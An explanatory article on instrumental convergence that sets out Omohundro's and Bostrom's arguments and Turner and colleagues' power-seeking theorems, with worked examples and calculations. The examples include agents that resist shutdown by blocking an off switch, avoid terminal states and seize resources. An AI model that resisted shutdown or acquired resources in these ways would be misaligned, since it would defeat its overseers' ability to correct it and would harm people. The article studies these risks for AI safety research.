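# Long-horizon reward maximization and the case for instrumental convergence

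## What do "instrumental convergence", "return" and "horizon" mean?

Instrumental convergence is the thesis that agents with very different final goals are likely to pursue a few of the same means, such as staying in operation and gaining resources, because those means are useful for a wide range of goals. An agent is anything that chooses actions to bring about some outcome, such as a person, a company or a chess program. The thesis has become a central argument in AI safety, the field concerned with keeping AI systems from doing serious harm, because it would let people predict some of what a very capable machine would do without knowing its goal. Even a machine with a harmless goal might resist shutdown or take things that people need.

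The first arguments for the instrumental convergence thesis were informal. Alexander Turner and colleagues later proved mathematical versions of it for agents that maximize reward over a long or endless future. Language models, the AI systems that most people now use, began instead as predictors of the next word in a text, and their makers have since added training for reward. Judging how closely these models resemble the agents in the theorems requires a few terms from reinforcement learning and an exact statement of the thesis.

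### The thesis and its two halves

The computer scientist Steve Omohundro (2007), in *The Basic AI Drives*, argued that sufficiently advanced AI systems of any design will tend to improve themselves, protect their goals from modification, protect themselves from harm, and acquire resources. He called these drives, which he defined as "tendencies which will be present unless explicitly counteracted". His usual example is a robot whose goal is to play good chess. Omohundro (2016), in *The Basic AI Drives in One Sentence*, argued that such a robot should try to stay on because it plays no chess when it is off. Omohundro (2009), in *AGI-08 Talk*, the transcript of a conference talk from March 2008, predicted that a powerful chess robot would also break into other machines to copy itself, and steal resources, even though its goal includes neither survival nor theft.

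The argument depends on a machine pursuing its goal consistently, and Omohundro offered a reason to expect this. Someone who prefers Memphis to New York, New York to Chicago and Chicago to Memphis will drive in circles, burning fuel and ending up no better off by their own standards. He argued that a system able to inspect and rewrite itself would find and fix such inconsistencies until it behaved like the rational agent of economics, which gives every outcome a number (its utility) and maximizes the expected total. In *The Superintelligent Will*, Nick Bostrom (2012) was less sure about this pressure toward consistency. Writing about incoherent probabilities rather than circular preferences, he pointed out that an agent loses little by its incoherence if it never expects to meet a bookie who could exploit it, and may save effort by leaving it alone. The theorems assume a maximizer, but it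 is open to dispute whether capable systems must become one.

Bostrom also gave the thesis its name and its standard wording. In his wording, one can identify several instrumental values (things worth having as means) that, if attained, would make an agent more likely to reach its goal, for "a wide range of final goals and a wide range of situations", and many intelligent agents are therefore likely to pursue those values. He disliked the word "drive" because it suggests an urge. Most people file their tax returns because not filing would interfere with nearly everything else they want, but nobody would say they have a drive to file.

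The first clause is a claim about whether a means, such as computing power, would in fact help with most of the goals an agent might have. The second is a prediction about behaviour, so it also requires that the agent notice the means would help, be able to get them without giving up too much, and choose its actions for their consequences. Bostrom argued that more intelligent agents are more likely to recognize their instrumental reasons, but he also listed cases where those reasons are weak or absent. An agent with reliable expert advice may have little use for intelligence of its own. He also cites the sea squirt, whose larva swims until it finds a suitable rock, attaches itself permanently, and then digests part of its own brain. An agent that arrives late may find that rivals already hold all the resources within reach.

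One condition in Bostrom's argument for self-preservation is that the agent has a final goal "that extends some way into the future". Such an agent has a reason to keep existing, because it can then act later to bring the goal about. An agent whose goal concerned only the present moment would not have this reason. In reinforcement learning, a number specifies how far into the future a goal extends.

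### A robot, a charger and an off switch

Reinforcement learning is the branch of machine learning in which a program learns by trial and error to earn reward, a number that its designers attach to results they like. For example, a cleaning robot's program might read the robot's state every minute (its location, its battery level and whether it is on) and select an action, such as cleaning, driving or charging. The robot then receives a reward, 1 if it picked up dirt that minute and 0 otherwise, and enters a new state. If the probability of each next state depends only on the current state and action, this setup is a Markov decision process, or MDP. A policy is a rule that gives an action for every state.

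The quantity to maximize is the return, the sum of the rewards from now on, usually with later rewards weighted less:

G = r1 + γr2 + γ²r3 + …

Here r1 is the next reward and r2 the one after it. The discount rate γ (gamma) is a number from 0 to 1, and each further step into the future multiplies a reward's weight by γ. In reinforcement learning, a γ near 1 therefore means a far-sighted agent. The name "discount rate" can mislead, because economists use it the other way round, so that a high rate means future rewards count for less. Bostrom uses it in the economists' sense when he remarks that a very high discount rate would discourage an agent from investing in technology. An optimal policy is one that no other policy beats in expected return.

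Suppose the robot's battery has two minutes left. If the robot keeps cleaning, it earns 1 a minute until the battery runs out, then 0 forever. If it spends three minutes driving to the charger and recharging, it earns 0 for those minutes, then 1 a minute forever, assuming for simplicity that one charge never runs out. The return is 1 + γ for cleaning and γ³ + γ⁴ + γ⁵ + … = γ³/(1−γ) for charging.

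- With γ = 0.5, carrying on is worth 1.5 and charging 0.25.
- With γ = 0.9, carrying on is worth 1.9 and charging 7.29.

The robot, the room and the rewards are the same in both cases, but the better plan is different. The weights 1, γ, γ² and so on add up to 1/(1−γ), which is a rough measure of the horizon, or how far ahead rewards still count. The horizon is 2 minutes in the first case and 10 minutes in the second. The two plans are equally good when γ is about 0.755, which gives a horizon of roughly four minutes.

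Suppose the robot also has an off switch. Its battery is full, but in two minutes someone will come in and switch it off for good, unless it spends the first minute pushing the door shut. Leaving the door open earns 1, 1, 0, 0, …, for a return of 1 + γ again. Shutting it earns 0, 1, 1, 1, …, for a return of γ/(1−γ). At γ = 0.5, leaving the door open has the higher return, 1.5 to 1. At γ = 0.9, shutting it does, 9 to 1.9. As with the chess robot, the reward has no term for staying on, but staying on can still increase the return. Omohundro's "unless explicitly counteracted" would correspond here to a penalty for shutting the door. If the designers subtract 10 for doing so, the return from shutting it drops to −1 at γ = 0.9, which is worse than leaving it open. At γ = 0.99 the return is still 89 after the penalty, so the penalty is far too small to prevent it.

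These calculations belong to the first half of the thesis. They show which plan earns more, but not whether a particular robot, trained in a particular way, would ever discover the plan that involves the door.

Designers often divide the robot's experience into episodes. Each episode has a fixed end, after which they reset everything and no later reward counts. This limits the horizon even when γ is 1. If the episode lasts four minutes, the robot with the low battery earns 2 by carrying on and 1 by charging. At five minutes the plans tie, and from six minutes on charging wins. In a continuing task, the agent acts and learns in one unbroken stream with no episodes, which is how David Silver and Richard Sutton, two leading researchers in the field, want future AI systems to learn. An undiscounted sum can grow without limit in such a task, so researchers often compare policies by average reward,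 the reward per step in the long run. Carrying on averages 0 and charging averages 1, because the three minutes lost at the start don't affect the long-run average. As γ approaches 1, the discounted comparison comes to agree with the average-reward comparison. The return from charging, multiplied by 1−γ, is 0.97 at γ = 0.99 and gets closer to the average reward of 1 as γ increases.

Bostrom argued that discounting the future need not eventually stop an agent from gathering resources. Imagine an agent that discounts exponentially and sends out probes to collect matter from distant stars. What a probe launched in 100 million years would bring in is worth almost nothing today. But the present value of the resources needed to launch it has shrunk by the same factor, so the launch can still be worthwhile when the time comes. Discounting affects that choice through the delay between using the resources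 and getting the return, which was three minutes for the robot at the charger.

### How companies build language models

A language model such as Anthropic's Claude or OpenAI's GPT is a large neural network trained in stages. In the first stage, pretraining, its developers run it over an enormous body of text split into tokens, which are words or pieces of words. At each point the network assigns a probability to every possible next token, and the training procedure adjusts the network to raise the probability of the token that actually came next. The resulting next-token predictor can continue almost any text, but it has not been trained to complete tasks.

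Reinforcement learning comes after pretraining. The model receives a task, such as a mathematics problem or a software bug, and produces an attempt, which may run to many thousands of tokens and include commands to a computer. A human rater, another model or an automatic test then scores the attempt, and training makes the choices that led to high scores more likely. The terms used for the robot carry over fairly directly. The state is the text so far, the action is the next token, the policy is the model, and an episode is one task, with the reward often arriving only at the end. These terms fit pretraining much less well, because the model's guess about one token doesn't affect which text comes next.

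### Minsky's machine

The best-known illustration of instrumental convergence in mathematics comes from Marvin Minsky, a co-founder of MIT's AI laboratory. Suppose people build a machine to prove the Riemann hypothesis, an 1859 conjecture about how the prime numbers are distributed. The machine might work out that the available computers are too weak, and take over the Earth's resources to build better ones. *Riemann Hypothesis Catastrophe*, a reference entry on the forum LessWrong, describes a larger version in which the machine converts all the matter in the solar system into computing hardware and wipes out humanity in the process. The entry attributes the idea only "possibly" to Minsky.

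A machine whose goal is to find a proof may have reason to keep acquiring resources after it finds one. Bostrom made this point with an agent whose only goal is to make 32 paperclips. Having made them, an agent that maximizes expected utility could still use extra resources to check repeatedly that there are 32 and that they meet the specification. Each check adds less expected utility than the one before. But if checking uses up nothing the agent cares about, and no other action has a higher expected utility, the agent keeps checking and acquiring the resources to do so. A goal that sounds modest can therefore be open-ended in effect, because some further action would always raise expected utility a little.

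AI has since proved the Riemann hypothesis, and no machine seized any resources in the process. On 20 November 2026 Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic, announced a proof that he had found with Claude. *An Anthropic mathematician just solved math's most famous problem* (Williams, 2026) described the proof as 17 million lines of Lean, a language in which a computer can verify every step. *Alpöge/Claude proof of the Generalized Riemann Hypothesis* (Rubinstein, 2026) reported the next day that all 175,187 files had passed, and that a second, independently written checker had found no errors in anything the main theorems depend on.

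This barely changes the case for Minsky's argument. His machine has a standing objective, the means to expand, and a problem too hard for the hardware it starts with. The system that found the proof worked under different conditions. *Has the Riemann hypothesis fallen?* (Häggström, 2026) attributes the result to "judicious and patient prompting" of an unreleased model. Alpöge chose the line of attack and steered the work towards it, although by his own account Claude far outpaced him near the end. Existing computers were also enough to find the proof, so there was much less to gain from seizing more. Only a system that met Minsky's conditions could count for or against his argument, depending on whether it expanded.

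An earlier attempt came closer to a test because its goal really was out of reach. Anthropic described how Claude worked on the hypothesis itself in the summer of 2026, failed to settle it, and found a related new result. Claude then offered to write up the findings as a paper and recommended that a human number theorist check them. That is mildly reassuring about Claude, but it tells us little about an agent with an open-ended objective, since nothing suggests that Claude had one.

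The proof does undermine the story's assumption that a machine able to prove the Riemann hypothesis would have to be the kind of agent Minsky imagined. In *Riemann is Good News For Alignment*, Snider (2026) called it lucky that superhuman research arrived before broad autonomy in the real world, but also accidental, since the laboratories are training for autonomy as well. Eliezer Yudkowsky, who has long argued that advanced AI threatens human survival, drew the opposite lesson. In remarks reproduced in *Claude and Levent Alpöge Prove the Riemann Hypothesis* (Mowshowitz, 2026), he argued that the methods should carry over to anything one can definitely test, including building better AI. Both were predicting what the next systems will be like, which doesn't affect whether Minsky's reasoning holds for the machine he described.

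To prove instrumental convergence, one has to state exactly what the agent maximizes, over how long a future, and which actions are available to it. Researchers have done this for Markov decision processes (MDPs), which raises the question of which kinds of system satisfy the theorems' assumptions.

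## What do the power-seeking theorems prove, and what do they assume?

A proof that power is useful for most goals needs definitions of "power" and "most goals". Benson-Tilsen and Soares (2016), in *Formalizing Convergent Instrumental Goals*, made an early attempt with a toy universe divided into regions. The agent holds a stock of resources, which make more actions available to it, and it values the final state of each region separately. Suppose it is indifferent to one region, can extract resources there without a lasting loss, and could use them to get a better result elsewhere than it could without them. Benson-Tilsen and Soares proved that every optimal strategy then extracts resources from that region. The result also holds if the agent has a mild preference about the region, as long as the gain elsewhere is larger than anything at stake there.

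In the worked example, the regions consist of 0s and 1s. The agent can burn a digit to gain a unit of energy, or use a unit to flip a digit, and it tries to end with as many 1s as possible, with some regions counting for more than others. If one region (say, the one where people live) counts for nothing, the agent burns every digit there, or all but one, provided there are enough 0s to flip elsewhere. If the region does count, the agent still flips or burns the 0s there until at most one remains.

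These proofs assume that the world contains resources as a separate ingredient and that resources help with the agent's goal. Alexander Turner called this a big assumption in *Seeking Power is Often Convergently Instrumental in MDPs*, an informal essay from 2019. He wanted to start instead from the set of futures an agent can still reach, which every Markov decision process has. In *Optimal Policies Tend To Seek Power* (2021), Turner, Smith and colleagues proved theorems on that basis and illustrated them with a small graph.

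### A world with eight states

The agent begins at Start and moves once per time step.

| State | Where the agent can go next |
|---|---|
| Start | L0, R0 or End |
| L0 | L1 or L2 |
| L1 | L1 or L2 |
| L2 | L1 |
| R0 | R1 or R2 |
| R1 | R1 or R2 |
| R2 | R1 or R2 |
| End | End |

The agent can stay in L1, R1 or R2 indefinitely, but from L2 it has to go back to L1. This is the only difference between the left and right branches. End is a terminal state, which the agent can never leave. The table contains no rewards because the aim is to find out how much we can infer about optimal behaviour from the layout alone.

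A policy's visit distribution lists the total time it spends in each state, with later steps discounted just as the return discounts later rewards. For the policy that goes right and then stays in R1, the entries are 1 for Start, γ for R0, γ²/(1−γ) for R1 and 0 for everything else. With γ = 0.9, the nonzero entries are 1, 0.9 and 8.1. The entries for any policy add up to 10, the horizon at this γ.

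A reward function r gives each state s a reward r(s). A policy's return is the sum of each state's reward multiplied by that state's entry in the policy's visit distribution. The optimal value of s, written V*(s), is the highest return attainable from s. The environment's layout fixes which visit distributions are available, and the reward function only determines which of them is best.

Some visit distributions can never be the only best one. Alternating between R1 and R2 is an example, because if either state has a higher reward than the other, the agent does better by staying there. Turner and colleagues call such distributions dominated and can ignore them. Alternating between L1 and L2 is not dominated, because if L2 has a high reward, alternating is the only way to keep collecting it.

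### How often is an action optimal?

Someone who doesn't know an agent's reward function can represent their beliefs about it as a probability distribution over reward functions. An action's optimality probability is the probability, under that distribution, that some optimal policy takes it. Suppose each state's reward is drawn independently and uniformly between 0 and 1. As γ approaches 1, the optimality probability is about 47% for going right from Start, 29% for going left, and 24% for going to End. At γ = 0, when only the next state's reward counts, it is one in three for each action.

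Optimality probability is a reasonable way to make "useful for a wide range of goals" precise. Turner's essay gives the example of someone who has to get to a random point on Earth as fast as possible. Driving to the nearest airport is the best first step for most destinations, so it has a high optimality probability, but not for someone who owns a jet that can take off from anywhere. So whether an action is convergent depends on what the agent can do.

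But it also depends on the distribution. Someone certain that the only reward is in L0 should expect the agent to go left, whatever the layout. So Turner and colleagues needed a definition of "most goals" that doesn't depend on choosing a favourable distribution.

### POWER

Their measure of power has the same difficulty. It starts from a view common in philosophy, that power is the ability to achieve a range of goals. The optimal value of a state measures how well the agent can do from there for one goal, so the average over many goals measures how well it can do in general. With some adjustments this average becomes POWER, in capitals to distinguish it from the everyday notion:

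POWER(s, γ) = (1−γ)/γ × E[V*(s) − r(s)]

E is the average over reward functions drawn from the chosen distribution. The formula leaves out r(s) because the agent is already in s and cannot change that reward. The factor (1−γ)/γ turns a total into an average per step.

With the uniform rewards from before, the values are easy to work out:

- At End the agent has no choice, so it earns the same random reward at every step. The average of a number drawn uniformly between 0 and 1 is 1/2, so POWER is 1/2.
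- At R1 the agent can settle in R1 or R2, whichever is better. The larger of two such numbers averages 2/3, so POWER is 2/3.
- At L1 the agent can have the better of L1 and L2 on the first step, the third, the fifth and so on, but has to be in L1 on the steps between. POWER is (2/3 + γ/2)/(1+γ), which is always between 1/2 and 2/3.

With n places to settle, all reachable in one step, the figure is n/(n+1), so POWER approaches 1 as the options multiply.

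An action seeks more POWER than another if it leads, on average, to states with at least as much POWER. The definition only compares actions, one step at a time. In his essay, Turner asks whether a clown who steals millions from organized crime and then burns the money has gained power. By this definition, the theft was POWER-seeking, and burning the money gave that POWER up. Most optimal policies also gain POWER and eventually give it up, because they gather options in order to use them.

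If rewards lie between 0 and 1 and two states can each reach the other in one step, their POWER differs by at most 1−γ. So for a far-sighted agent, with γ close to 1, a step it can immediately undo makes almost no difference to POWER. Only irreversible steps can change POWER much, and the clearest example is entering a terminal state.

Because POWER is based on optimal value, it counts anyone who buys a lottery ticket as having the power to win, since some policy picks the winning numbers. In an appendix, Turner and colleagues propose a variant that averages over the policies an agent would actually come up with, which may be far from optimal, but their main theorems use the original version.

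### "Most" as a vote

The orbit of a reward function is the set of all reward functions produced by rearranging its rewards among the states in every possible way. Turner and colleagues compare an orbit to an electorate. Each reward function in it counts as a vote for right if right is optimal and left is not, and as a vote for left if the reverse is true. Right is optimal for "most" reward functions if it gets at least as many votes as left in every orbit.

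The eight reward functions that give 1 to a single state and 0 to the other seven form one orbit. Only left is optimal if the 1 is in L0, L1 or L2, and only right is optimal if it is in R0, R1 or R2. If the 1 is in Start or End, left and right are equally good. Each action is therefore the only optimal one for three of the functions, and this tie is enough for right to meet the definition.

A slightly richer orbit shows the difference between the branches. It consists of the 56 reward functions that put 10 on one state, 6 on another and 0 on the rest. If policies are compared by average reward, going right is better under 22 of these functions, going left is better under 17, and the two tie under the other 17. The gap comes from the cases with 10 on L2. The agent can be at L2 only every other step, for an average of 5, so it does better by getting 6 on every step at R1 or R2.

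The same definition works for distributions over reward functions, which also have orbits. If a distribution treats all states alike, as the uniform one does, swapping states leaves it unchanged, so its orbit has only one member. In that case, "most" means the inequality holds for that distribution.

This requirement is strong because it must hold in every orbit, not just on average. But it is also weak, because it only rules out the opposite result being more common within an orbit. It also counts every member of an orbit equally, although people may be far more likely to write some reward functions than others.

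### Keeping options open

Proposition 6.9 in the 2021 paper compares two actions, a and b, available in the same state. Suppose that swapping certain pairs of states turns every course of events possible after b into one possible after a. Then for most reward functions, a is at least as likely to be optimal as b and leads to at least as much POWER. This holds for every γ from 0 to 1.

In symbols, let F(s, a) be the set of visit distributions available from state s if the agent takes action a there, and let φ (phi) be a rule that swaps pairs of states. If φ turns every member of F(s, b) into a member of F(s, a), then

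P(a is optimal at s) ≥most P(b is optimal at s)

E[POWER after a] ≥most E[POWER after b]

where ≥most means "at least as large, for most reward functions or distributions". There are two side conditions. For the claim about optimality, the agent must have no third way into the states that a and b lead to. For the claim about POWER, b must not lead back to s.

The proof needs nothing more than swapping and counting. For the eight-state graph, with right as a and left as b, it goes like this:

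1. Let φ swap L0 with R0, L1 with R1, and L2 with R2, and leave Start and End where they are. Applying φ twice restores the original.
2. Take any route through the left branch and replace each state by its partner. The result is always a possible route through the right branch. The reverse fails, because staying in R2 forever would become staying in L2 forever, which the graph doesn't allow.
3. Choose any reward function r for which left is optimal and right is not. Its best left route, p, has a higher return than every right route. Now swap the rewards according to φ, and call the new reward function r′. Under r′ the partner of p, which is on the right, earns exactly what p earned under r.
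4. No left route can match this under r′. It earns what its partner on the right earned under r, and that was less than p. The route to End earns the same as before, so it doesn't beat the partner of p either. Right is therefore optimal under r′ and left is not.
5. Two different reward functions never become the same one under φ. Each vote for left thus has its own vote for right in the same orbit, and left can't win.

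For example, when γ is near 1, a reward of 10 at L1 and 6 at R2 favours left, and swapping to 10 at R1 and 6 at L2 favours right. But 10 at L2 and 6 at R1 favours right, and so does the swapped version, 10 at R2 and 6 at L1. Both reward functions in a pair can favour right, but they can't both favour left, because the agent can stay in R2 and not in L2. Whenever a has an extra option of this kind, and that option is the unique best one for some reward function, the reverse of the proposition is false.

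The same reasoning suggests that when an agent has to cross a room with a vase in it, optimal policies tend not to break the vase immediately. After breaking it, the agent can still do everything it could before, except what requires an intact vase. Turner and colleagues acknowledge that the condition is hard to meet in practice, because the counterpart has to match at every step.

### Where far-sighted agents settle

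The condition is much easier to meet for an agent that maximizes average reward, because only the share of time it spends in each state in the long run matters, not the steps along the way. A list of these shares is called a recurrent state distribution, or a "long-run pattern" here. The graph has six long-run patterns from Start: stay in L1, split the time between L1 and L2, stay in R1, stay in R2, split the time between R1 and R2, or stay in End.

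Theorem 6.13 compares two sets of long-run patterns, X and Y. Suppose that swapping some states turns every pattern in Y into a pattern in X, and that the patterns in X and Y share no states with any other pattern that could be uniquely best. Then for most reward functions, an average-reward maximizer is at least as likely to settle in X as in Y:

P(X, average) ≥most P(Y, average)

On the graph, the two left patterns can be mapped onto two of the three right patterns, so agents tend to settle on the right. Larger environments often have this regularity. For example, if a robot can reach three similar rooms, any two of them contain a copy of the third.

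Corollary 6.14 applies the theorem to a single state x in which the agent can stay. If the agent could also stay in some other state, then

P(any pattern except staying in x, average) ≥most P(staying in x, average)

and if there is a third such state, the reverse is false. To prove it, swap x with one of the others.

The majority here can be large. Suppose the agent could settle in n states besides x. For each reward function that makes x strictly best, swap the reward of x with that of each of the other n states in turn. This gives n reward functions for which x is not best. No two swaps produce the same function, because the state that now has the highest reward of the n+1 is the one that was swapped with x. So x can be strictly best for at most 1 in n+1 members of any orbit. On the graph, the agent could settle in three states besides End, so End is strictly best for at most a quarter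 of any orbit. Turner and colleagues leave open how the majority grows in general when an environment has many symmetries.

So far this covers only where an agent ends up, and the agent might still pass through x on its way somewhere else. But if x is terminal, the agent can't leave it, so an agent that settles anywhere else must never enter x. If designers represent shutdown as a terminal state, then for most reward functions an average-reward maximizer avoids shutdown. Turner and colleagues conclude that such agents would generally prevent people from deactivating them if they physically could.

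They illustrate this with Pac-Man. They keep the rules of movement and the ghosts but discard the score, so that any state of the screen can have any reward. In the position they show, a ghost kills Pac-Man immediately if he goes left, while the other directions lead to thousands of possible long-run patterns. Most reward functions therefore favour another direction, even though hardly any resemble the usual score.

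The example also shows that the conclusion depends on what counts as a single state. In the 2021 version, the game-over state displays the final position, so different deaths can lead to different terminal states. The corollary applies to each of these separately, so it gives most agents a reason not to die now but doesn't rule out dying later in another position that happens to have a high reward. In Turner's essay, all deaths lead to the same generic screen, which supports the stronger conclusion that most agents that care enough about the future avoid the ghosts.

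The essay also gives a smaller example from tic-tac-toe against an opponent with fixed replies. In one position, a single move keeps the game going and can lead to five final boards, while each of the other moves ends the game at once. If final boards are assigned random rewards, regardless of who wins, the move that continues the game is best for 50% of reward functions and each alternative is best for 10%.

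### What remains unproved

Optimal policies do not seek POWER by definition, as a counterexample from Turner and colleagues shows. An agent can go north, to a state from which it has three possible places to settle, or northeast, to a state from which it has only two of those three. With uniform rewards and γ approaching 1, the northern state has a POWER of 3/4 and the northeastern one 2/3. Yet going north is optimal with a probability of only 1/3, because the extra place is the best of the three only a third of the time and going north is otherwise a detour. POWER depends on the average value of what an agent can reach, whereas optimality probability depends only on which action is better, not on how much better it is. Turner's essay has a more extreme case, in which a particular distribution of rewards and a particular γ make it optimal about 91% of the time to enter a state with no further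 choices.

The theorems link POWER to optimality at a fork, where two actions lead to separate sets of long-run patterns and one set contains a copy of the other. Turner and colleagues think such forks are reasonably common where actions are irreversible. Away from forks, agents' tendency to settle where there are more options doesn't imply that they tend to take the action with the most POWER.

Resource acquisition, the part of the thesis that worries people most after shutdown avoidance, remains unproven. Turner and colleagues conjecture that when γ is near 1, optimal policies tend to accumulate resources to the detriment of other agents, but they prove neither the accumulation nor the harm. They do show that POWER changes smoothly with γ, so an action that gains POWER at γ = 1 also gains it at values close enough to 1. They leave a similar extension of the average-reward result about optimal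 behaviour to future work.

Part of the obstacle is that a Markov decision process treats the whole world as one undivided state, as John Wentworth pointed out in a review published beneath *Seeking Power is Often Convergently Instrumental in MDPs*. That makes it hard to describe resources, several agents competing for them, or a part of the world that an agent doesn't care about. He suggested looking for the few nearby things that affect everything far away, such as the stockpiles in a strategy game, which limit what a player can build later. Turner agreed. Benson-Tilsen and Soares could prove a result about resources because they built resources and regions into their model. Turner and colleagues assumed less about the world, which limits what they can conclude about what an agent would take from it.

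The theorems count permutations of reward functions, so their claim about "most" of them can't show how often a careful designer would choose one that avoids bad forms of power-seeking. They prove that such reward functions are never a majority of their orbit, in the situations covered. Turner and colleagues accept that designers' efforts to pick good reward functions are relevant, but reply that it may still be hard to specify one that avoids bad forms of power-seeking. That is plausible, but the theorems don't prove it.

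Later work has been cautious about how widely such results apply. Tarsney (2025), in *Will artificial agents pursue power by default?*, built a more abstract model and concluded that the claim about power contains an element of truth but may have limited predictive use. Thorstad, in *What power seeking theorems do not show*, questions the step from such theorems to predictions about real AI systems. In 2023, Turner added a note to his own essay calling it "beautiful, correct in its narrow technical claims, and practically irrelevant to alignment", because he thought it gave an unrealistic picture of what reward functions do in reinforcement learning.

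### The assumptions

The 2021 theorems rest on the following assumptions. Not every result needs all of them.

1. **Finite states.** The world has a finite number of states, and the agent has a finite number of actions.
2. **Full observability.** The agent always knows exactly which state it is in. A Pac-Man player who can see the whole screen meets this condition, but a robot with a camera doesn't.
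3. **Reward on states.** Reward depends only on the current state. It doesn't depend on the action the agent takes or on how it got there, unless the description of the state already includes that information.
4. **A fixed reward function.** The same reward function applies from beginning to end, and the agent's policy is the one that is best for it. The observer may be uncertain which reward function it is.
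5. **Far-sightedness.** Theorem 6.13 and Corollary 6.14 concern average reward, which is the limit as γ approaches 1, and the main argument about shutdown depends on them. Proposition 6.9 holds for every γ, though how strongly an environment favours one action can still vary with it.
6. **Shutdown as a terminal state.** Switching the agent off puts it in a state it can never leave, and there are other states in which it could settle. If people can restart the agent, shutdown isn't terminal. If there are many different "off" states, the corollary applies only to each one separately.
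7. **Suitable symmetry.** One set of options must contain an exact copy of another. Irregular randomness in the environment can spoil the match, and the theorems don't cover options that are merely similar.
8. **Optimality.** The agent follows an optimal policy. Trained systems rarely do in complex environments, and Turner and Tadepalli (2022) extended the approach to a range of other ways of making decisions.

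## How does the length of the horizon change the result?

Corollary 6.14, which supplies the argument about shutdown, covers only agents that maximize average reward. An agent with a finite horizon might behave differently. In a small enough world, one can calculate exactly how the tendency to avoid shutdown weakens as the horizon shrinks.

### "Off" or a hub

An agent can either enter "off", which is a terminal state, or enter a hub, which leads one step later to any of N states where it can stay. Each state's reward is an independent random number, uniform between 0 and 1, and the agent knows all the rewards before it chooses.

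Let x be the reward at off, h the reward at the hub, and M the highest reward among the N states. Off pays x at every step, for a return of x/(1−γ). The hub pays h once and then M at every later step, for a return of h + γM/(1−γ). Multiplying both returns by 1−γ turns them into averages per step:

off: x

hub: (1−γ)h + γM

The agent should choose off if x is larger than the weighted average on the second line. That average always lies between 0 and 1, and a uniform random number exceeds a given value v with probability 1−v. So the probability that off is optimal is 1 minus the expected value of the second line. The expected value of h is 1/2 and that of M is N/(N+1), which gives

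P(off is optimal) = 1 − (1−γ)/2 − γN/(N+1)

With N = 9, this simplifies to 0.5 − 0.4γ.

| γ | Horizon in steps | Off is optimal |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 | 50% |
| 0.5 | 2 | 30% |
| 0.9 | 10 | 14% |
| 0.99 | 100 | 10.4% |
| approaching 1 | endless | 10% |

At γ = 0, the agent compares two random numbers, so it is equally likely to choose either option. As γ approaches 1, only the state where the agent settles matters, and off is one of ten states that are equally likely to be best. *Optimal Farsighted Agents Tend to Seek Power* (Turner, Smith and colleagues, 2019), the first version of their paper, proves general forms of both results. At γ = 0, every available next state is equally likely to be optimal. As γ approaches 1, if every route ends in a state where the agent stays, each of those states is optimal for an equal share of the reward functions. In the paper's example, a textbook grid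 world, 10/11 of reward functions favour avoiding the shutdown state. Both results hold whenever the states' rewards are drawn independently from the same continuous distribution. The straight line between the two extremes is specific to the uniform distribution.

The figure for Off falls by 40 percentage points between γ = 0 and the limit, and 36 of those points are already lost at a horizon of ten steps. In this world, a ten-step horizon is enough to give an agent a strong tendency to avoid shutdown.

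The percentages describe a population of reward functions, and those that switch do so at different values of γ. For example, with x = 0.8, h = 0.3 and M = 0.9, off is better until γ reaches about 0.83, a horizon of six steps, and the hub is better after that. If x is 0.89 instead, the switch comes at a horizon of 60 steps. Because x can be arbitrarily close to M, some reward functions switch only when γ is arbitrarily close to 1. Over the whole range of γ, about 41% of reward functions switch from off to the hub. About 1% switch from the hub to off, because the hub itself has the highest reward and off the second highest, so only a short-sighted agent prefers the hub. These results assume that agents choose perfectly, and one that is merely close to optimal may take either option when the returns are nearly equal.

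### Episodes instead of discounting

Now suppose that there is no discounting, but the episode ends T steps after the choice. Off earns Tx in total, and the hub earns h + (T−1)M. Dividing both by T gives

off: x

hub: (1/T)h + (1 − 1/T)M

These are the earlier lines with γ = 1 − 1/T. An episode of one step corresponds to γ = 0, two steps to 0.5, ten to 0.9 and a hundred to 0.99. The percentages in the table carry over unchanged. This agrees with the rule that the horizon is 1/(1−γ) steps.

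The match is exact only because the hub delays the agent by a single step. Suppose that the agent has to pass through d states in a row before it reaches the nine places to stay, each of the d states having its own random reward. With discounting, the probability that off is optimal becomes 0.5 − 0.4γ^d. In an episode of T steps it is 0.1 + 0.4d/T if T is larger than d, and 50% otherwise. For a delay of ten steps:

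| Horizon in steps | Off is optimal, with discounting | Off is optimal, in an episode |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 50% | 50% |
| 10 | 36% | 50% |
| 100 | 13.8% | 14% |
| 1,000 | 10.4% | 10.4% |

The two methods differ most when the delay is about as long as the horizon, because an agent that discounts still gives some weight to rewards beyond the horizon.

The factor γ^d comes from a general rule about POWER. Turner and colleagues proved that if an agent has no choice for d steps, its POWER at the start is a weighted average of its POWER after the wait, with weight γ^d, and the average reward, with weight 1 − γ^d. The average reward is the POWER of a state with no choices. A wait can therefore change which of two positions is more powerful. In one example, an agent can either choose immediately between two places to stay or wait one step and choose between three. With uniform rewards, waiting for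 the three places gives more POWER only if γ is above 2/3, which corresponds to a horizon of three steps.

In the far-sighted limit, the delay stops mattering because γ^d approaches 1 for any fixed d, which is why Turner and colleagues could write that their 10/11 figure holds regardless of the complexity of the steps needed to prevent a shutdown. At a finite horizon, that complexity matters a great deal. If preventing shutdown takes ten steps, an agent trained on ten-step episodes gains nothing on average from doing so.

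The opposite case is a world without delay, in which the agent can go directly to any of the nine states or to off. Off is then optimal for 10% of reward functions at every γ, including 0. Consistent with the result for γ = 0, each of the ten next states is equally likely to be the best, and nine of them are not off. So even an agent that looks only one step ahead usually avoids shutdown if the alternatives are one step away.

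### Acquiring resources as an investment

Avoiding shutdown preserves what an agent can already do. Acquiring resources usually means giving something up first, as when a company builds a factory or a robot stops to recharge. Suppose an agent earns 1 per step, but can instead earn nothing for k steps and then g per step from then on. Carrying on is worth 1/(1−γ), and investing is worth gγ^k/(1−γ). Investing pays only if

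g > γ^(−k)

In an undiscounted episode of T steps, carrying on earns T and investing earns g(T−k), so investing pays only if

g > T/(T−k)

and never if T is at most k. For an investment that takes 20 steps, g has to exceed these values:

| Horizon in steps | γ | With discounting | In an episode |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 0.9 | 8.2 | never pays |
| 40 | 0.975 | 1.66 | 2 |
| 100 | 0.99 | 1.22 | 1.25 |
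| 1,000 | 0.999 | 1.02 | 1.02 |

An agent with a horizon of ten steps would have to multiply its earnings by more than eight to justify the wait, while an agent with a horizon of a thousand steps would have to improve them by just over 2%. Far more resources offer a 2% improvement than an eightfold one, so a longer horizon makes many more of them worth investing in.

A longer horizon also justifies larger investments. *the advantage of not being open ended*, a post on LessWrong, illustrates this with a woodcutter who has a dull axe. If there are ten trees to fell, it is worth sharpening the axe until another minute of work would save only six seconds per tree. If there is only one tree, each extra minute of sharpening has to save at least a minute of chopping, so the woodcutter may do best not to sharpen the axe at all.

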